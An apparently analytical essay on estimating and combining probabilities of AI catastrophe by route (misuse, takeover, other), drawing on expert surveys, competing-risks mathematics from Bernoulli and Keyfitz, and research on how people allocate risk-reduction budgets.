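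This study defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, so Hurricane Katrina would have qualified. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.35% chance that AI experts in the tournament gave to a catastrophe by 2030, because the tournament's definition required the deaths of more than 10% of humanity.

A better comparison is with the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey of its expert panel in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031 was 25%. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031. This is lower than the 21.5% that Saeri and colleagues' experts gave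 to a single risk over a slightly shorter period, even though 50 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million. Intangible harms, which only Saeri and colleagues counted, may explain part of the difference, but otherwise the two panels disagree badly.

The institute's panel also estimated the probability of a catastrophe that would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. Assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030, the median expert gave a 10% probability to a catastrophe caused by AI and 15% to one from any cause, which passes the second check. To find AI's share of the risk, the institute divided each respondent's AI estimate by their total and then took the median of these ratios, which was 67%. This order is right because it compares each person's AI estimate with their own total. Assuming slow progress, the median estimate for an AI catastrophe was 2%, and AI's share of the risk was about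 30%.

Experts who attributed a high share of the risk of catastrophe to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. The share an expert gives AI therefore depends on whether she counts a nuclear war in which AI advised the generals as an AI catastrophe.

Combining the 10% and the 2% into one overall estimate requires the probability of each level of progress. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* spotted a problem with using the panel's answers for this. The institute had asked what percentage of panelists would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best description of events. A respondent who is certain that progress will be slow, but expects 20% of her colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 20% for rapid progress. Treating that answer as the probability of rapid progress would raise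 her estimate of AI catastrophe from 2% to 3.6%.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models the first question from Grace and colleagues' survey and had each one choose the most likely primary cause from a list of four. The median risk estimate was 10%. On average, 88% of a model's answers named rogue AI, 10% an AI race, 1% organizational failures and almost none malicious use.

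Multiplying 10% by 88% to get an 8.8% risk from rogue AI would be a mistake, because a model that gave rogue AI a 51% share of the danger and malicious use 49% would name rogue AI every time. The answers are compatible with a misuse risk anywhere from almost zero to nearly 5%. They are also weak evidence about the real risk, since, as Kauk notes, the models were probably trained on published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

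None of these three studies reports misuse, takeover and their total for the same endpoint, period and respondents. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an older paper from 2023, comes closer. Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, it gives a 5.7% chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control and 6.0% through other AI routes, for a total of 11.7%. It counts mixed cases as loss of control.

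The numbers add up because the modelers started with a 26% chance of any AGI-related catastrophe and split it into parts. This guarantees that the numbers pass the third check, so passing is no evidence that they are right. The 26% came from Metaculus forecasts, which gave a 38% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 46% chance that such a catastrophe, if it happened, would be due to an AI failure. The modelers multiplied these and divided the result by 65%, their chance of AGI by 2070.

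That calculation fails the first check. An AI failure may not include misuse, yet misuse accounts for much of the 6.0%. A bloodless dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe under their definition, but it would not kill a tenth of humanity. The division also assumes that every AI catastrophe by 2100 requires AGI by 2070. The result depends heavily on the Metaculus forecasters' 46%. Half that figure would have given a total of about 5.9% instead of 11.7%.

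They also describe the 5.7% as the probability of an existential catastrophe *given* loss of control, but it is the probability that both happen. In their model, a catastrophe through loss of control has a 9.1% chance of happening, so the probability that such a catastrophe is permanent is 5.7/9.1, about 63%. The same probability for other AI catastrophes is 6.0/16.9, about 36%. In the model, the two routes are therefore about equally likely to end in permanent disaster, but a loss-of-control catastrophe is much harder to recover from.

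### Rescaling and the smallest adjustment

Suppose a forecaster gives first-cause probabilities of 10% for misuse, 20% for takeover and 5% for other AI routes, but a total of 25%. The routes add up to 35%, so her numbers are inconsistent. An analyst who cannot ask her again could repair them in two ways:

| | Misuse | Takeover | Other AI routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 20% | 5% | 25% |
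| Rescaled | 7.1% | 14.3% | 3.6% | 25% |
| Smallest adjustment | 7.5% | 17.5% | 2.5% | 27.5% |

**Rescaling** multiplies every route by 25/35. This preserves their relative sizes, which is convenient for comparing them, but it assumes the total is correct and that she overestimated every route by the same proportion. The students who judged causes of death were closer to the truth on the parts than on the total, so rescaling would have made their answers worse.

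When the estimate of total risk is larger than the sum of the estimates for the listed causes, rescaling those estimates to match the total also assigns them the risk from unlisted causes. Rescaling the superforecasters' extinction forecasts would raise the estimate for AI from 0.38% to 0.81%, even though no forecaster had changed their mind about AI.

**The smallest adjustment** changes all four numbers as little as possible, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared changes. Sharing the 10-point gap equally lowers each route's estimate by 2.5 points and raises the total by 2.5. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a repair of this kind always improves the forecaster's score if the score is the sum of her squared errors. Here it improves by 0.0025 whether misuse, takeover, another route or no catastrophe happens. This improvement is tiny, and it doesn't show whether the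 risk is nearer 25% or 35%.

This method treats a change from 5% to 2.5% as equal to one from 20% to 17.5%, although the first halves the estimate. A route of 1% would fall below zero, so the analyst would have to set it to zero and adjust the others again. The result also depends on how finely the forecaster divides the routes. If the forecaster had split takeover into two versions of 10% each, every number would have moved by 2 points instead of 2.5, and takeover would have ended up at 16% instead of 17.5%. The analyst can give more weight to the numbers she trusts, but the result then depends on her own judgment.

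Both repairs erase evidence of the original problem. The forecaster may have used a longer period for the routes than for the total, or counted hybrid catastrophes twice. In either case, the forecaster needs to answer a new question, because the answer can't be calculated from the original estimates.

### Eliciting estimates in sequence

Another method avoids inconsistency from the start by asking for each probability assuming particular outcomes for the earlier steps. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues apply it to four ways humanity could survive, all of which must fail for humanity to be destroyed. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. If they don't, a ban might. If both fail, AI's goals might lead it to leave humanity alone. If they don't, people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

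If someone gives each of the four ways of avoiding destruction a 50% chance of working, given that the earlier ones failed, their estimates imply a 6.25% chance of destruction. At 10% each, the chance of destruction is 66%, and at 90% each it is 0.01%. The estimates can also differ. Someone with most faith in AI's goals might give 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, which implies a 21.6% chance of destruction.

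The sequence also settles how to classify cases that fit two categories. If governments ban research that would have failed anyway, one could credit either the ban or the technical barriers. Cappelen and colleagues credit the barriers, because they consider a ban only in worlds where the barriers would not have stopped the research.

They report a chance of destruction between roughly 24% and 81% for someone who gives each of the four between 5% and 25%, but the lower figure should be 32%, since 0.75⁴ is 0.316. They also write that their strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times as likely as their pessimist does, but 6,561 is the ratio of the pessimist's chance of destruction to the optimist's. The optimist's chance of survival is 99.99% and the pessimist's is 34%, so the optimist considers survival only about three times as likely.

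A consistent sequence can still leave something out. Cappelen and colleagues mention that one could add a step for other survival stories. If that step had a 20% chance of working, the 6.25% would fall to 5%. Each extra step lowers the result, as it does in a chain of steps leading to catastrophe, like Carlsmith's. If people are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 0% or 100%, an analyst can therefore lower the result just by dividing the future into more steps.

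The later questions are also hard to answer. An expert estimating whether people could disable a hostile AI has to imagine a world where technical barriers, bans and attempts to give AI safe goals have all failed. Those failures are evidence about how competent people are in that world. If she gives her ordinary estimate instead of accounting for this evidence, the product of her estimates will be wrong, and no consistency check will reveal the error.

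Asking a forecaster about misuse and takeover in both orders exposes some of these errors. Suppose she gives a 10% chance of a misuse catastrophe by 2050, and a 15% chance of takeover by then if there is no misuse catastrophe. Her total chance of at least one of the two is 10% + 0.9 × 15% = 23.5%. Starting with takeover, she gives 18%, and then 8% for misuse if there is no takeover, for a total of 18% + 0.82 × 8% = 24.6%. The one-point difference is unimportant, but if the totals had been 20% and 35%, she would need to think again about how the routes are related.

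### A protocol for route estimates

Someone who wants estimates that others can check and combine could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the endpoint, the deadline and the rule for catastrophes with several causes. The endpoint should include permanent loss of control, and hybrid catastrophes should have their own category.
2. Ask for the total before showing any list of routes, and again afterwards. The difference shows how much the list changed people's minds.
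3. Ask every expert for the first-cause probability of every route, including hybrid catastrophes and "any other AI cause". Give a few examples of the last, so that people don't forget it.
4. Ask for misuse and takeover in sequence, in both orders.
5. Show each answer as a percentage and as odds, and ask whether both look right. Let experts who can't settle on a number give a range. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that policymakers are not restricted to asking for probabilities.
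6. Run the four checks on each expert's answers while she is still available. If they conflict, let her choose which to change, and keep the originals.
7. Average only after the checks. Report means and medians for the routes and the total, and publish the individual answers without names.

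## Working out what reducing one route achieves

An official deciding how much to spend on preventing misuse needs to know how much that would reduce the total risk. In the main example, with hazards of 1% a year for misuse and 2% for takeover, misuse causes the first catastrophe in 150 out of 1,000 worlds over 20 years. If people made misuse impossible, 29 of those worlds would suffer a takeover later in the period, so only 121 would survive the full 20 years. The total risk would fall by 12.1 percentage points, from 45.1% to 33.0%. This drop is smaller than both the first-cause probability of misuse (15.0%) and its standalone probability (18.1%).

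If the routes are independent, removing one lowers the total probability of catastrophe by that route's standalone probability times the chance of avoiding the other. For misuse this is 18.1% × 67.0%, or 12.1 points, and for takeover it is 33.0% × 81.9%, or 27.0 points. These reductions add up to 39.1 points, but removing both routes would lower the total by 45.1 points. The 6-point difference is the probability that both catastrophes would have happened, since removing only one route would still leave the other catastrophe in those cases.

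The longer the period, the more time the other route has to destroy worlds saved from the first. Over 100 years, misuse comes first in 31.7% of worlds, but removing it lowers the total risk only from 95.0% to 86.5%.

### Bernoulli's calculation for smallpox

Daniel Bernoulli faced this problem in 1760, when he tried to persuade the French Royal Academy of Sciences that everyone should be inoculated against smallpox. According to *Smallpox and the double decrement table* (2012), his memoir contained the first life table to separate two causes of death. An English version appears in *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (Bernoulli and Blower, 2004).

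Bernoulli followed 1,300 newborns, using death rates from a table by the astronomer Edmund Halley. He assumed that each year smallpox infected one in eight of those who had never had it, and killed one in eight of those it infected. On these assumptions, smallpox killed 17.1 children in the first year, so 1,017.1 would have reached their first birthday without it, instead of 1,000. Other diseases killed 133 of the 1,000 in the second year, so Bernoulli assumed they would have killed the same share of the 1,017.1, which is 135.3. He repeated this step for every year up to age 25.

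By age 24, smallpox had killed 98.3 of the original 1,300 people, but without it only 79.7 more would have been alive. Other diseases would have killed the remaining 18.6, about a fifth of those saved from smallpox. In the main example, takeover destroys about the same proportion of the worlds saved from misuse.

Bernoulli found that ending smallpox would raise life expectancy at birth by 12%, from 26 years 7 months to 29 years 9 months. The gain was this large, even though smallpox caused only about one death in thirteen, because most of its victims were small children who might have lived for decades.

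### The Taeuber paradox

Keyfitz (1977), in *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?*, noted that cancer caused nearly 18% of deaths in the United States, so a cure would at first lower the death rate by almost that much. But everyone dies eventually, and one could argue that a cure would only let people die of heart disease instead. He called the conflict between these two arguments the Taeuber paradox, after the demographer Conrad Taeuber, who had drawn attention to it.

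Keyfitz thought both arguments went too far, since the benefit depends on how soon the people saved would die of something else. At 1964 death rates, ending cancer would have added 2.265 years to the life expectancy of American males, or about 3%. The gain is small because most people who die of cancer are old enough that they would otherwise soon die of heart disease.

To measure this, Keyfitz used a number *H*, the percentage by which life expectancy rises when death rates fall by 1% at every age. If *l*(*a*) is the share of people who survive to age *a*, then

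*H* = −∫ *l*(*a*) ln *l*(*a*) d*a* / ∫ *l*(*a*) d*a*

*H* is 1 if the hazard is the same at every age. It is 0 if everyone dies at exactly 75, because a small change in the rates then makes no difference. For American males it was about 0.2. Each cause of death has its own *H*, and these add up to the overall *H*, so the effects of small reductions can be added even though the effects of complete cures cannot. The *H* was 0.03 for cancer and 0.084 for heart and kidney disease.

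The timing of AI risks also matters if the goal is to delay catastrophe. With the constant hazards in the main example, the first catastrophe comes after 33 years on average, and removing misuse delays it to 50. Suppose instead that takeover were impossible for 40 years and then certain. The first catastrophe would still come after about 33 years on average, and misuse would still cause it a third of the time, but removing misuse would delay it by only 7 years instead of 17.

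These calculations assume that the causes are independent. Keyfitz expected people saved from cancer to be more prone to other diseases than average, so he treated his figures as upper limits. He added that if cancer and heart disease are just two results of aging cells, it would be better to attack aging itself. For AI, the equivalent of aging might be a race between developers that makes both misuse and takeover more likely.

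We can't tell from the record how the routes depend on each other, so we can't tell how much removing one would achieve. Peterson's bounds put the standalone probability of takeover between 30.1% and 45.1%. Removing misuse could therefore lower the total probability of catastrophe by between 0 and 15.0 percentage points. This range doesn't include any effect that removing misuse might have on the takeover hazard.

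### Why the most dangerous route deserves extra weight

If the routes are independent, the chance of surviving both is the product of the chances of surviving each, so reducing one risk helps more when the other is lower. If the takeover hazard were 10% a year instead of 2%, removing misuse would lower the total risk by less than 3 percentage points instead of 12.1.

In the main example, the chance of surviving takeover is 67.0% and the chance of surviving misuse is 81.9%. Raising the first by one percentage point adds 0.82 points to overall survival, while raising the second by one point adds 0.67. The gain is 22% larger for takeover because takeover is the more dangerous route.

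Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out the best way to divide a budget among several independent risks. Let *s<sub>i</sub>* be the chance of surviving risk *i* with no spending, *v<sub>i</sub>* the share of the budget spent on it, and *a<sub>i</sub>* the amount by which the whole budget would raise that chance. The aim is to maximize the product of

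*s<sub>i</sub>* + *a<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>*

over all the risks. The best plan depends on the ratio *s<sub>i</sub>*/*a<sub>i</sub>*. Money goes first to the risk with the lowest ratio, which rises as its chance of survival improves. Once it matches the next lowest, those two risks share the money so that their ratios stay equal, and so on.

They give an example in which the chances of surviving two routes are 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because it makes the overall chance of survival 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%).

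Suppose that in the main example the whole budget could add 10 percentage points to the chance of surviving whichever route it was spent on. Spending it all on takeover would lower the total risk from 45.1% to 36.9%. An even split would lower it to 37.4%, and spending it all on misuse would lower it to 38.4%. Misuse should get the first dollar only if spending were at least 22% more effective against misuse than against takeover.

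### How people divide the money

Elga and colleagues then tested whether people divide money this way. Participants imagined running an organization that fights existential risks and divided $100 million among three independent dangers. The analysis covered 2,072 Americans who passed a comprehension check, each of whom solved 6 of 120 problems.

Participants spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured evenness by entropy, which is zero if all the money goes to one risk and about 1.10 if each gets a third. The best allocations had an average entropy of 0.83, but participants' allocations in the first experiment averaged 1.03. Participants gave more to risks that money could reduce easily, but they gave far too little weight to how likely each risk was to kill everyone in the first place.

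Rewording the problem didn't improve people's allocations. One version described the chances of survival instead of the chances of disaster. Another also showed how many times larger each chance would become if that risk got the whole budget, and 59% of the people who saw it failed the check, compared with about a third in the other versions.

*The Worst-First Heuristic* (Lewis, Feiler and Adner, 2022) found the opposite bias in nine experiments with 3,653 participants. Suppose success requires two events with chances of 20% and 40%. Adding 15 percentage points to the first or 30 to the second gives the same overall chance, 14%. Participants preferred to improve the first, even when they could instead add 34 points to the second, which gives 14.8%.

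The results may conflict because the tasks differed. Lewis and colleagues asked participants to evaluate improvements to one of two chances, so the worse chance stood out. Dividing a budget among three risks may instead encourage people to give something to each. Neither study tested officials with real budgets, although Lewis and colleagues repeated their result with a sample of managers.

Elga and colleagues recommend showing decision-makers whole budgets, each labeled with the total risk it would leave, instead of asking them to compare projects one at a time. The earlier experiments partly support this, because the bias disappeared when people chose between two complete gambles. But the bias persisted when people evaluated one improvement at a time, even with the overall chance displayed, so labeling the total risk may not be enough on its own.

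### When every risk is small

One problem in the paper has risks of 98%, 91% and 57%, which together leave less than a 0.1% chance of survival. In an online discussion, a reader objected that real risks are much smaller. If every risk is at most 10%, the chance of surviving each one is close to 1, so adding up the separate reductions gives nearly the right answer.

Elga agreed that the effect is modest in that range. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, a small improvement in the first is worth 10% more than the same improvement in the second. If the first chance is 80% instead, improving it is worth about 24% more. He also cited Appendix D of *The Precipice*, where Toby Ord notes that the effect hardly matters when all the risks are very close to zero.

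If the two risks are independent, Ord's estimates of 1 in 10 for unaligned AI and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war imply that reducing the AI risk is worth 11% more than reducing the nuclear risk by the same absolute amount. For someone with estimates like his, finding out which projects reduce risk most cheaply matters far more than adjusting for this 11% difference.

Later dangers can make a larger difference. *High risk, low reward* models a future in which every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction, *r*. A world that survives this century can expect 1/*r* centuries of value, counting this one. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a twentieth of a century if *r* is 20%, but half a century if *r* is 2%. Reflective Altruism's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* lists ignoring this background risk as one of the errors that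 inflate estimates of the value of preventing a catastrophe. Background risk reduces that value less if it falls after a few centuries, since a world that gets through them may then last a very long time.

### If a survivable disaster would have forestalled takeover

Forestalling makes the value of preventing misuse harder to calculate, because fewer misuse disasters could mean fewer restrictions on AI. In the earlier three-state model, survivable disasters had a hazard of 5% a year and could change the takeover hazard. Suppose all of these disasters come from misuse, and terminal misuse has an independent standalone probability of 18.1%. The table gives the total risk of a terminal catastrophe over 20 years under different policies:

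| Takeover hazard after a disaster | No prevention | Prevent only survivable misuse | Prevent only terminal misuse | Prevent both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 40.8% | 45.1% | 27.7% | 33.0% |
| Unchanged | 45.1% | 45.1% | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| Doubled | 52.1% | 45.1% | 41.6% | 33.0% |

If disasters halve the takeover hazard, preventing all misuse lowers the total risk by 7.8 points instead of 12.1. If they double it, the reduction is about 19 points, more than the standalone probability of misuse. Preventing only the survivable disasters raises the total risk in the top row, much as safety measures do in the "Climb to Armageddon" argument.

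Preventing all misuse could also raise the total if terminal misuse were unlikely enough, which with halving means a standalone probability below about 7.3%. But the table counts only terminal catastrophes and leaves out deaths from the smaller disasters.

To include them, let *D* be the harm from a survivable disaster and *C* the harm from a takeover. Let *r*<sub>0</sub> be the chance of takeover if people prevent the disaster, and *r*<sub>1</sub> the chance if it happens. Preventing the disaster reduces expected harm if

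*D* > (*r*<sub>0</sub> − *r*<sub>1</sub>) × *C*

Prevention breaks even when the two sides are equal. If the disaster would leave the chance of takeover unchanged or raise it, the right side is zero or negative, and prevention is worthwhile no matter how small the disaster is.

In an earlier example, a major disaster lowered the takeover risk by about 2 percentage points by making a lasting restriction more likely. If a takeover would kill 8 billion people, that reduction would save about 160 million lives in expectation. Taken literally, this would count against preventing almost any disaster that would kill fewer people than that.

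That conclusion assumes that the response to the disaster never increases the takeover hazard. A 9% chance that the disaster doubled that hazard would cancel the benefit, and no forecaster has the evidence to tell 5% from 15%. Uncertainty doesn't by itself change an expected value, but here a small change in a guess can decide whether the disaster lowers or raises the expected hazard, while its victims die in either case.

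People can also seek the restriction without the disaster, through campaigning or a treaty. If that made a restriction just as likely, the disaster would only add harm. Some safeguards, perhaps including DNA screening, protect against both routes, and weakening one in the hope that a disaster would lead to a restriction could directly increase the risk of takeover.

Bernoulli faced a similar choice, because inoculation itself killed some children. Körner, in *Mathematics and Smallpox*, quotes Voltaire's report that people on the Continent thought the English mad for giving their children "a certain and unpleasant disease to prevent an uncertain evil". Bernoulli asked what would happen if inoculation claimed "a certain number of victims". He took one death in 200 as the worst case, which cut less than two months from a gain in life expectancy of more than three years. On his figures, inoculation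 would have lengthened the average life unless it killed more than about one child in nine.

His estimate could have been wrong by a factor of 20 without changing the conclusion, and doctors could check it by counting deaths among inoculated children. The children who took the risk also gained the protection. Nobody can run such a trial for AI disasters, and people killed in a disaster would not benefit from a ban that followed it.
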